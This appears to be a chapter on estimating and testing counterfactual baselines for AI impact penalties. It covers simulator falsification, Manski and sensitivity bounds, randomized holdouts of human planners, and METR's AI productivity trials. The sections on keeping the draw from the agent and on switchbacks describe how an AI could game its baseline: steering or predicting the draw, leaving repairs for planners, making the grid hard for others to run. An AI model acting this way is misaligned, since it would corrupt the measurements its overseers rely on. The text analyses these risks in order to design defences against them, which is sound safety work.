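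The operator can easily add a placebo test by applying the method that produces Q̂ to outages from before the AI arrived and checking whether it finds an "effect" of the AI in those years. The test is stronger with several years of earlier data. Imbens and Xu cite a study of lottery winners that had six years of earnings from before the win and passed such tests convincingly. A failure would show that the AI's districts differ from the others in some way the log does not record. The operator could then still use the log to rule out some forecasts, but not to produce a single trustworthy baseline. Passing would make the baseline more credible for the schedules that appear in the log. To test the baseline for schedules that the AI never chooses, the operator would have to run the planners' policy some of the time.

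## Showing a simulator wrong when it cannot be shown right

A simulator of the grid can produce a baseline prediction for any schedule, including those the AI never chooses. The operator will want to compare the simulator with the logs before relying on it, but that comparison can mislead because unrecorded causes may have influenced which districts got which schedule. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) developed a test for digital twins, which are simulators that predict how something real, such as a patient or a car, will respond to different actions. The test can show that a simulator is wrong but not that it is right, and it stays valid however strong the hidden influences are.

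### What counts as correct

Cornish and colleagues call a simulator interventionally correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for almost every starting condition and every sequence of actions. The right distribution is the one that would occur in reality if someone imposed those actions. For starting data x₀ and actions a₁ to a_T, written a₁:T, this means

distribution of X̂₁:T(x₀, a₁:T) = distribution of X₁:T(a₁:T) given X₀ = x₀

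where X̂ is the simulated course of events and X is the real one.

Because the definition concerns distributions, a correct simulator must give the right outage rate for, say, districts with old equipment after five weeks of the planners' schedule, as a KL penalty requires. It need not predict which districts will have outages in week 10. It also gives the right distribution for a policy that reacts to events, if the policy uses only observations the simulator includes. If the simulator leaves out the hum of transformers, this guarantee does not cover the engineers who send a crew when they hear it.

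The obvious test of a simulator, running it with the recorded actions and comparing its results with the records, can favor the wrong simulator. Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old ones into a skid. Drivers with old pads know this and avoid braking hard, but nobody recorded the age of the pads, so hard braking appears to work well in the data. A simulator that treats every car as having new pads matches the data, while one that correctly includes the skids looks inaccurate.

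### Why a log cannot certify a simulator

Suppose the planners ran half of all district-weeks and had outages in 1% of them, and would have done equally well in the other half, which the AI ran. Now suppose a second grid is identical except that the planners' schedule would have caused an outage in every week the AI ran. Nobody tried the planners' schedule in those weeks, so the two grids produce the same log, however long it is. But using the planners' schedule every week would give an outage rate of 1% on the first grid and 50.5% on the second, so no simulator can be correct for both.

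Cornish and colleagues prove the general result with the same construction. If people sometimes took actions other than those in a given sequence, the data alone do not determine what that sequence would have led to. They treat this as a form of Holland's fundamental problem, and say it seems less well known among people who build digital twins.

Extra assumptions can remove the obstacle, and randomizing the actions is one way to justify those assumptions. They are also justified when the recorded history and the actions completely determine each outcome, because no hidden cause can then affect it. This is true of a gridworld without randomness and may be true of some simple physical systems, but not of a power grid exposed to storms.

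The theorem shows that the log alone can't establish any statement that guarantees a simulator is correct, so the operator can't certify a simulator from the log alone. To refute one, the operator has to find a statement that must be true if the simulator is correct and show that the statement is false.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski derived bounds that provide such statements. Let p be the share of cases in which people took action a, and m the average outcome in those cases. The average outcome if everyone had taken action a is

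E[Y(a)] = p·m + (1 − p)·r

where r is the average that action a would have produced in the remaining cases. The data say nothing about r, but if every outcome lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H, then so does r. Therefore

p·m + (1 − p)·L ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ p·m + (1 − p)·H

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) illustrates partial identification with a problem that Manski considered in 1989. Researchers want to know how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, but they can find only some of the people they first interviewed. The missing people might all have homes or might all still be homeless, so the data give only a range for that probability. Interviewing more people at the start would make the estimate of the range more precise without narrowing it. To narrow it, the researchers would have to find a larger share of the people they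 first interviewed.

The quantilizer's log is incomplete in the same way. With p = 0.1, m = 0.02, L = 0 and H = 1, the formula gives the earlier range for the planners' outage rate, 0.002 to 0.902. The correct KL penalty for the quantilizer could therefore be anything from 0 to about 2.2 nats. The log refutes only simulators that put the planners' outage rate below 0.2% or above 90.2%. Even the lower limit assumes that the planners choose their schedules without using unrecorded knowledge. If they used the top tenth only in weeks when those schedules were sure to prevent an outage, their true rate could be zero.

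For rare outages, the bounds can refute underestimates much more easily than overestimates. Suppose again that the planners ran half of the district-weeks and that 1% of those had outages. Their outage rate across all district-weeks must then be at least 0.5%, so a forecast of 0.1% is too low. But the upper bound can never be lower than 1 − p, the share of cases with other actions. To show that a forecast of 1% is too high, the operator would need a log in which more than 99% of cases followed the planners' schedule. This is a problem for an outcome penalty, because overestimating rare outages makes the agent's penalty too small.

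Bounds on a whole distribution contain slightly more information than bounds on its individual thresholds. Suppose two-thirds of cases followed the planners' schedule, and a third of those left between 1,000 and 2,000 homes without power. The true probability of that range is then at least 2/9. Molinari gives an example with these proportions in which a distribution assigns the range only 1/9 but still satisfies the bound for every threshold, such as "at most 1,000" or "at most 2,000". An operator testing a forecast for a KL penalty should therefore check ranges as well as thresholds.

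Statisticians have long found worst-case bounds frustrating. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran used them for missing survey data in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too conservative. The interval for the difference between two actions is always as wide as the full range of outcomes and often includes zero.

### Using what happened along the way

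The bounds get wider as sequences of actions get longer. If a coin toss decides each week whether a district follows the planners' schedule, the district will follow it for all five weeks in only one five-week stretch in 32. The interval for five weeks of the planners' schedule then covers 97% of the possible range.

But a sequence that is rare overall may be common in particular circumstances. Suppose the operator wants to test a simulator's predictions for inspecting a transformer in week 1 and sending a crew in week 2, in cases where the inspection finds the transformer overheating. The log has 1,000 records:

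| What happened in week 1 | Records | Crew sent in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10 | 0 |
| Inspection found no overheating | 790 | 10 |
| Inspection found overheating | 200 | 180 |

Only 190 of the 1,000 records follow the sequence, so Manski's interval for all transformers has a width of 0.81. The operator can't look only at the 200 overheating transformers, because some of the 10 that nobody inspected may have been overheating too.

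Cornish and colleagues follow each record for as long as its actions match the sequence, and keep it if it fits the chosen description up to that point. Here they would keep 210 records, the 200 overheating transformers and the 10 without an inspection. The outcome under the full sequence is known for 180 of them. If 9 of the 180 had an outage, the true rate for overheating transformers lies between 4.3% (9/210), if none of the other 30 would have had one, and 18.6% (39/210), if all of them would have.

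The general formula for the width is

width / (H − L) = 1 − P(A₁:t = a₁:t | X₀:N ∈ B₀:N)

where A₁:t are the actions people actually took, N is the number of steps for which they matched the sequence a₁:t, and B is the description of the group. The interval shrinks as the sequence becomes more common among the records kept. In the example its width is 1 − 180/210, or 0.14.

This method is safe because the uninspected transformers can only make the group too large, which gives the worst case more weight than it needs. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the interval without further assumptions, because for either end, some possible world fits the log perfectly and has exactly that average. They also show that the description has to be a range, such as a temperature above 90 degrees, because conditioning on the exact value of a continuous measurement generally gives no useful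 bound.

The last step is to allow for chance. Cornish and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives confidence limits that hold for any sample size. With 210 records, the margin is about 9 percentage points. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the test would therefore reject the simulator for predicting too many outages only if the simulator's predicted rate were above about 28%.

### The sepsis study

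Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with hourly records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, covering each patient's first four hours. The actions were the 25 hourly combinations doctors could choose from five dose levels of intravenous fluids and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

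They used 583 of the patients to decide which treatment sequences and groups to test, and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. This gave 721 combinations of a physiological quantity, a treatment sequence and a group of patients. For each, they tested whether the simulated average was too low and whether it was too high, which made 1,442 hypotheses. They then ran 26,115 simulations, each starting from a real patient's data, and set the tests so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

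The results for five of the quantities show the range:

| Quantity | Rejections with the new bounds | Rejections with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Heart rate | 0 of 162 | 0 of 46 |

Pulse failed at least one test on ten quantities. The new bounds led to 85 rejections across nine of them, and Pulse failed on the tenth, arterial oxygen pressure, only under Manski's bounds. Overall, about 6% of hypotheses were rejected under the new bounds and about 3% under Manski's, although Manski's led to a larger share of rejections for skin temperature. When Cornish and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a less cautious method that relies on large samples, rejections under the new bounds rose from 85 to 281.

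The failures were consistent enough to help a developer. Pulse tended to put chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. Pulse starts each run with default values for eight of the nine quantities that failed under the new bounds, whereas users can enter a patient's own heart rate and breathing rate. The default values may therefore explain part of the error, though the study did not test this. A grid simulator that started every district with a typical transformer could fail similarly.

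Comparing the simulator directly with the records would have been misleading in both directions. For bicarbonate in the blood, Cornish and colleagues show one case in which the simulated and recorded averages were close, yet the test refuted the simulator in the first hour. In another case the averages were further apart, but the test did not refute the simulator in any of the four hours. The size of the gap matters less than whether hidden differences between patients could explain it. Even a small gap is hard to explain that way if nearly everyone in a group got the treatment. If few patients did, they may have been unusual, so a simulator that does not match their results may still be right about the whole group.

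### What a passed test leaves open

Pulse's heart rate predictions passed all 162 tests, but this doesn't show that they are correct. The intervals may have been too wide or the samples too small to reveal an error. Wide intervals can still reveal some errors, and Cornish and colleagues got some rejections when only about 30% of the relevant patients had received the treatment sequence. But if almost nobody followed a sequence, nearly any prediction about it will pass.

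The tests also do little to check predictions of extreme outcomes. Worst-case bounds require a lowest and a highest value, so Cornish and colleagues cut off each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles of a sample of its recorded values. A simulator could badly misjudge the highest values and still pass. A grid operator who cut off the number of homes without power in this way could not test predictions about the largest blackouts.

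The method also requires the process to respond to actions the same way at deployment as it did in the records. A simulator tested on data from before the AI replaced many of the transformers might no longer describe the grid, unless its starting data include the replacements. The method treats the records as independent, although records from districts hit by the same storm are not. Taufiq adds that the study's way of choosing patient groups may not scale to data with many more variables.

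Evidence that a simulator is right requires more assumptions. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) proposes comparing simulated and real outcomes under the action each person actually received. Laudy assumes that if the error in this comparison is at most ε, the error under the other action is at most ε + δ, where δ allows for extrapolation. One check Laudy suggests is to simulate two conditions known to have the same effects and see whether the simulator is equally accurate for both. Laudy acknowledges that the assumption can fail without warning. In the brake-pad example, even the initial comparison with real outcomes fails to expose the wrong simulator, because it matches the recorded results of hard braking.

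### Assuming that hidden causes have limited influence

Sensitivity analysis allows for hidden causes that may have influenced the recorded actions, but assumes a limit on how much. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) notes that much recent work uses the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. This model sets a limit, Λ, on the factor by which a hidden cause can change the odds of an action from the odds given the recorded context alone. If the recorded context gives even odds that a district follows the planners' schedule, then with Λ = 2 a hidden cause can shift those odds to at most 2 to 1 in either direction.

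This can narrow the interval a lot. Suppose the planners ran half of the district-weeks and had outages in 1% of those. With Λ = 2, their rate in the AI's weeks would have been between 0.5% and 2%, so their overall rate would be between 0.75% and 1.5%. Manski's bounds for the same log run from 0.5% to 50.5%.

Sensitivity analysis can also rule out overestimates that Manski's bounds allow. Suppose the planners handled half of the weeks and had severe outages in 0.01% of them, and a simulator predicts that they would have had outages this severe in 1% of all weeks if they had handled every week. The simulator can be right only if their rate in the AI's weeks would have been 1.99%, which is 199 times their recorded rate. That is possible only if Λ is at least 199. An operator who considers such a strong hidden influence impossible can reject the forecast, provided that the log is long enough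 to measure the recorded rate.

The danger is choosing a limit that is too low. In the grid where the AI gets all the old districts, the records show an outage rate of 0.4% under the planners, and the true baseline for the AI's districts is 1.6%. Setting Λ = 2 gives a range of 0.2% to 0.8%, which excludes the true baseline. The range includes it only if Λ is at least 4, and the operator could not learn this from the log. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that observational data alone cannot identify the right limit, and develops bounds that do not need one.

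*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its sensitivity range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if the chosen limit is realistic. It is more informative to report how large the limit would have to be to change the conclusion (199 in the outage example). The operator can then compare that figure with known influences, such as how strongly equipment age affected managers' choices.

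Cornish and colleagues suggest adding limits of this kind to their test. The test would then refute more simulators, but it could also refute a correct one if a limit were false.

Sequences of decisions are harder. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) use a related limit, Γ, on the hidden influence at each decision. They show that a small influence at every step can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a factor of 1.5 each week could compound to a factor of about 58 over ten weeks.

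The bounds are much more useful if hidden causes affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis patients whose unrecorded heart failure influences whether they get antibiotics on arrival, after which staff follow standard procedures. They tested their method on simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the bounds could still support a choice between policies at Γ above 5 when hidden causes affected a single decision, but stopped being informative at about 1.5 when hidden causes affected every decision.

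The single-decision version could suit a grid where managers used their own judgment once, to choose which districts to give the AI. After that, the AI's weekly choices depend only on inputs the operator can store. The version would not suit records in which engineers overrode the schedule every week for reasons they didn't write down.

Recent work applies these methods to more problems. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model to choose policies as well as evaluate them. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) notes that earlier sensitivity methods concentrated on interventions that fix the action. It derives bounds for interventions that change the probability of a treatment and applies them to a study of victimization and offending. A reference policy based on human planners is also probabilistic, since planners do not always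 choose the same schedule in the same circumstances.

Even a strict limit on hidden causes would not narrow the quantilizer's range of 0.002 to 0.902. The quantilizer chooses its schedules by a random draw, so nothing confounds its log, and the range is wide only because of the schedules it never uses.

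## Running the reference policy on randomly chosen occasions

To learn about schedules the AI never chooses, the operator has to let someone else sometimes choose the schedule. Picking those occasions at random also avoids the confounding that distorts ordinary records.

Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire is an early version of this idea. In this thought experiment, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Because the AI might stay off, the probability of any event given that it stays off is well defined. That probability does not depend on how likely a blockage is, so the AI can be almost certain to start, as its builders would want. If nothing else affects the gas, a blockage also works like a coin toss that assigns treatment in a trial.

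The wire makes the comparison well defined but provides almost no observations. With a one-in-a-million chance of a blockage, designers would have to start about a million AIs to expect one to stay off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that even that one would not stay off for long, because people would doubt their probability estimates and try the switch again. In their proposal, the AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, and nobody else can use the wire to check them.

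### How many occasions to hold out

A tester needs the reference policy to run often. Each week, the grid operator could do the following:

1. A forecaster records Q̂ for every district, here the probability of a large outage if the planners' schedule runs there that week.
2. A random draw gives each district to the planners with probability ε and to the AI with probability 1 − ε.
3. At the end of the week, the operator compares the recorded forecasts with what happened in the districts the planners ran.

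The held-out districts are a random sample of all districts, so their outage rate also estimates what the planners would have achieved in the districts the AI kept. Real planners make the decisions, so the outage rate reflects knowledge they never write down, such as which transformers are humming. Any schedule they might choose can appear, including the nine-tenths that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never pick.

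With 100,000 district-weeks and ε = 0.01, the planners get about 1,000. If none of those has an outage, the 95% upper limit on the planners' outage rate is about 0.3%. For n outage-free cases, the limit is roughly 3/n. But a grid with 100 districts takes 19 years to produce 100,000 district-weeks, so the operator might prefer a larger ε:

| Held-out district-weeks, none with an outage | Upper limit on the outage rate | Time needed at ε = 0.01 | Time needed at ε = 0.1 |
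|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 years | 30 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 19 years | 2 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 575 years | 58 years |

Very rare outages, where an error in the baseline distorts a KL penalty most, are therefore out of reach for a single grid.

Moderate errors in the forecast of a more common outage are also hard to detect. If the planners see 10 outages in 1,000 held-out weeks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval includes 0.7%, so they could not reject a forecast of 0.7% even if the true rate were 1%. The operator would need about 6,800 held-out weeks to have an 80% chance of rejecting that forecast.

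The operator can make better use of a limited number of held-out cases by varying ε. For example, old districts could go to the planners 5% of the time and new ones 0.5% of the time. Weighting each held-out case by 1/ε would still give the right average for the whole grid, and the old districts would have ten times as many cases for testing their own forecast as they would at 0.5%.

### One draw for a whole episode

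Some penalties need forecasts that cover several weeks. If a forecast describes ten weeks under the planners, the operator could make one draw for the whole episode or a new draw every week.

With one draw per episode, a sequence of schedules s enters the log with probability

π_b(s) = ε · π0(s) + (1 − ε) · π_AI(s)

π_b(s) is at least ε · π0(s), so the importance weight π0(s)/π_b(s) is never more than 1/ε, however long the episode is. With ε = 0.01, no episode has a weight above 100.

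With a new draw each week, each week's weight can be as large as 1/ε. The weekly weights multiply, so the weight of a ten-week sequence can reach (1/ε)¹⁰, or 10²⁰ for ε = 0.01. This happens when the planners choose schedules that the AI never would. In that case, the log provides evidence about ten weeks under the planners only if all ten draws select the planners.

Drawing whole episodes gives the operator fewer separate cases. The 100,000 district-weeks make 10,000 ten-week episodes, of which the planners get about 100. If none of the 100 has an outage, the upper limit on the outage rate is about 3% per episode, or about 0.3% a week if the rate is steady. But if the rate changes as the planners' work takes effect, the operator may want to test the tenth-week forecast separately. There are only 100 cases of that week, so the upper limit on its outage rate is about 3%. Weekly draws are better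 for a penalty with a one-week horizon, since they provide 1,000 separate starting points.

### Scoring the recorded forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if outages occur in about 2% of the weeks with a forecast of 2%, about 1% of the weeks with a forecast of 1%, and so on. The operator can check this by grouping the held-out weeks by forecast and counting the outages in each group.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the earlier example, the planners' outage rate is 1.6% in old districts and 0.4% in new ones. A forecaster who predicts 1% everywhere is calibrated, and so is one who predicts the two rates separately, but only the second would give the right penalty in each district.

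A proper scoring rule can distinguish them. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Over 1,000 held-out weeks, the second forecaster's total should be higher by about 1.9 nats on average, but outages are so infrequent that the first forecaster would still score higher about one time in eight. Checking calibration separately in old and new districts would also show that the uniform forecast is miscalibrated, if the analyst thought to divide the districts by age.

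The forecaster has to record every forecast before the draw. A forecaster who already knew which districts the planners had could take more care over those forecasts than over the others, which the penalty depends on. If the operator uses held-out cases to improve the forecasting model, it needs further cases to test the new version. The forecaster also needs a reason to report honestly, and paying for accuracy on held-out occasions could provide one.

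### Keeping the draw away from the agent

An AI that could influence the draw would have a reason to assign the planners to the districts most likely to have outages. The planners' outage rate would then look high, later forecasts would rise, and the AI would be penalized less for its own outages.

Knowing the result of the draw in advance would be almost as useful to the AI as controlling it. If the AI knew in week 9 that the planners would run district 17 in week 10, it could leave an urgent repair for them. The operator should therefore make the draw on equipment the AI cannot reach and reveal the result only when the week begins. If the AI still runs the neighbouring districts that week, it should not learn the result even then, because it could keep the shared repair crews busy outside district 17.

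Secrecy does not prevent the AI from making the whole grid hard for anyone else to run. Suppose it gradually replaces standard equipment settings with ones that only it can interpret. The planners would then do badly wherever they were assigned by the draw. The held-out results would accurately measure the planners' performance, but on a grid that the AI had made unmanageable for them.

### The world in which a held-out occasion starts

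Every held-out week starts from the grid as the AI has left it, so the result tests the stepwise baseline, in which the planners take over now. It cannot test the never-deployed baseline, in which the planners were in charge all along.

Suppose the AI has put off tree-cutting for 59 weeks. If the planners took over in week 60, 3% of districts would have outages that week, but if they had run the grid from the start, only 1% would. More draws would give a more precise estimate of the 3% but would never reveal the 1%. If 3% of districts also have outages that week under the AI, its penalty is zero against the stepwise baseline and about 0.013 nats against the never-deployed baseline.

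To learn about the never-deployed baseline, the operator has to choose districts at random before the AI starts. For example, it could leave ten of the 100 districts with the planners permanently. By week 60, those ten would have provided 600 district-weeks of data, with about six outages if the rate is 1% per district-week, but only ten cases for week 60 itself. The comparison is valid only if the AI's work in the other 90 districts does not affect these ten. The grid as a whole still has only one history, so this method cannot show what would have happened to it without the AI.

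Medicine can avoid much of this difficulty because new patients keep arriving. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If researchers later refit the score to the records, the new score will underestimate the danger for those women, because the aspirin kept many of them from developing the condition.

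Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing some women at random who get no score. Their doctors treat them according to the best practice available without one, and researchers fit the next version of the score to their outcomes. They stress that women who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute. (Doctors would have left most of those women untreated because their scores were low.)

A woman in the held-out group usually starts her pregnancy unaffected by any earlier score, so her outcome is close to the never-deployed baseline. The match may not be exact, because her doctor may have learned from years of seeing other women's scores. The grid has no equivalent of a new patient, since the AI has already worked on every district it might hand over.

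### Spillovers between districts

With ε = 0.01, the AI usually runs the other 99 districts when planners run a held-out one. In the reference world, planners would run all 100. Suppose the AI books most of the shared repair crews, so that a single district run by planners has outages in 2% of weeks, compared with 1% if planners ran the whole grid. The held-out weeks would then support a forecast of 2%, and the AI's penalty would be too small because of harm the AI had caused.

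The operator could look for such spillovers by holding out 1% of districts in some months and 30% in others. If the planners do better when they run more of the grid, the districts are affecting one another. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that randomize over items and time periods together, and places them in a wider class of experiments that can detect spillovers.

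Another solution is to switch the whole grid at once. In a switchback experiment, the experimenter repeatedly turns an intervention on and off for an entire system (Hu and Wager, 2022, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*). When the planners control every district, their districts compete for crews only with one another, as they would in the reference world.

This greatly reduces the number of separate cases. Over 1,000 weeks with ε = 0.01, the operator would get ten held-out weeks for the whole grid instead of 1,000 separate district-weeks. Those ten weeks would still include 1,000 district-weeks, but one bad storm could affect 100 of them. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) lists large variance among the main difficulties of the method, because precision depends on how many times the experimenter assigns a policy.

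### Carry-over from week to week

The effects of one week's work can still carry over into the next when the whole grid is switched. Hu and Wager analyse systems in which the influence of the past shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each period. They find that the error of a standard switchback falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, whereas without carry-over it could fall in proportion to T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore requires an experiment eight times as long with carry-over, compared with four times as long without it.

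Their remedy is to ignore the first part of each block after a switch, called a burn-in period. This brings the error almost back to the faster rate. Suppose the AI's neglect adds one percentage point to the planners' outage rate in the first week after a handover, and the addition halves every week. The addition averages 0.47 points over a four-week block, but only 0.19 if the analyst drops the first two weeks.

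Whether the extra outages belong in the result depends on the baseline. They do for a stepwise baseline, because the planners would inherit the neglected grid and have to deal with it. For a never-deployed baseline, they are an error. A burn-in moves the measurement from the stepwise baseline toward the never-deployed one, but only to the extent that the grid recovers, and waiting a few weeks will not reopen a substation that the AI has closed.

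Carry-over is a smaller problem when a system recovers quickly. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an AI controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. The reference policy was the buildings' existing rule-based controller. One of their methods alternated the two controllers daily so that both would face similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Luo and colleagues could calculate these savings from real days under the old controller instead of predicting how much energy it would have used.

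A fixed schedule would be riskier with a more capable agent. A controller that could predict it would be off the next day could leave the building warm at midnight, and the other controller would have to spend energy cooling it. Randomizing the order would make this harder to plan.

The same system also ran the reference policy on some occasions that were not randomly chosen. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the AI handed control back to the existing controller when it had no safe action available. This probably happened more often when the plant was under strain, so treating these as held-out occasions would make the existing controller look worse than it was.

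*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchbacks in systems with strong carry-over, complex interactions between regions, high switching costs or rapid change. A power grid probably has at least the first three. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, an operator might do better to randomize groups of districts that share crews and lines, and to keep each group under one policy for the whole episode. This would limit spillovers without leaving only a handful of weeks to compare.

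### When people notice that the agent is gone

People may behave differently in a held-out week because they know it is held out. Planners who run one district in 100 may be out of practice, which would raise their outage rate above that of the reference world. They may also give that district more attention than they could give each district if they ran all 100.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest confining the AI to a sealed box for a related reason. The box hides whether the AI is active, so that knowledge of its existence does not change the world. On the grid, the operator could ask the planners to write schedules for all 100 districts every week and then let the draw decide which to use. The crews' work orders would not show who had written them. Writing every schedule before the draw would keep the planners in practice and stop them from favouring the held-out districts. However, the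 operator would still have to pay for a full planning staff, which may be the expense the AI was supposed to remove.

### The cost of withholding a useful system

If the AI halves the outage rate from 1% to 0.5%, holding out 1,000 district-weeks causes about five extra outages. That number is the same whether the operator collects those weeks over two years or 19, so a small ε spreads the harm out without reducing it for a given amount of evidence. If the AI is worse than the planners, the held-out weeks prevent outages.

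Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a useful score seems ethically doubtful, but argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to, because without a held-out group, errors in the score affect everyone. They describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, where doctors give treatment in proportion to the score. Repeatedly refitting the score to the records could make it settle at 30%. That score prompts a milder treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%, so the records appear to confirm the score even though the patient needed more treatment.

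The held-out group should be just large enough to produce an accurate score, because everyone in it goes without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include gradual change in the population, the total loss from this approach need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. With a thousand times as many people, the total loss would be about 100 times as large, so the loss per person would fall to about a tenth. The total loss from a method with a lasting bias grows in proportion to N.

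This favours large deployments. A company running the same maintenance AI on 50 similar grids could hold out a small share of each and combine the results. With only one grid, it would have to give up much more of the AI's benefit to learn as much.

### METR's first trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials that randomly withheld AI from people who could normally use it. The trials did not study outcome penalties, but they have the same structure. Working without AI was the reference policy, and the participants made forecasts in advance.

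Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

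| | Change in completion time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which leaves its size uncertain but excludes every forecast in the table. Using the tools had barely changed the developers' opinion of them. They had seen how long each task took with AI or without it, never both, and their estimates depended on the time they had not seen.

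The forecasts of time without AI correspond to Q̂. Their correlation with the actual times on the 110 tasks without AI was 0.59, so developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation does not show whether the forecasts were right on average, because doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged. The error in the predicted speed-up does not by itself show whether developers overestimated the time they would need without AI (an error in the baseline), underestimated the time they would need with it, or both.

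The developers' forecasts were imperfect but still made the trial more accurate. The raw averages suggested a slowdown of 34%, but the forecasts showed that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. An operator could likewise use Q̂ to correct for chance differences between held-out districts and the rest. Because every forecast is made before the random draw, a biased Q̂ would make this correction less effective but would not systematically favour either group.

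Becker and colleagues also checked 54 screen recordings for rule violations and found three cases of developers using AI when they should not have. They examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's output. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later AI systems.

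### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The 57 developers had worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

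METR considered these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among participants who answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

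The coin toss came after developers had chosen which tasks to submit, so it could not correct for that choice. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for 50 of them and make no difference to the other 50, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up, a perfectly randomized trial of the remaining 60 will show a saving of about 8%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make that estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 25%.

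*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. The estimated time saving was 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were like these, leaving them out would have lowered the estimate. METR thought its figures probably understated the benefit.

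Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

A grid operator could lose cases in the same ways. Managers might exempt districts they thought too fragile to hand back to the planners. The held-out sample would then omit the places where the planners would probably have the most outages, so the planners' outage rate would look too low and the AI's penalty would be too large. Engineers might also quietly follow the AI's schedule in a held-out week. The operator can limit the damage by making the draw for every district and recording each refusal afterwards. An analyst with a complete list of refusals can at least calculate worst-case bounds, but if managers can remove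 districts before the draw, nobody may know how many are missing.

METR considered several new designs. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit.

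### METR's later studies

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers about how they used AI tools and how much value the tools added to their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because answers varied widely and an AI model had estimated the salaries. It suggests making the question real by giving people some chance of actually losing access for a month. A month without access would be a held-out episode. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

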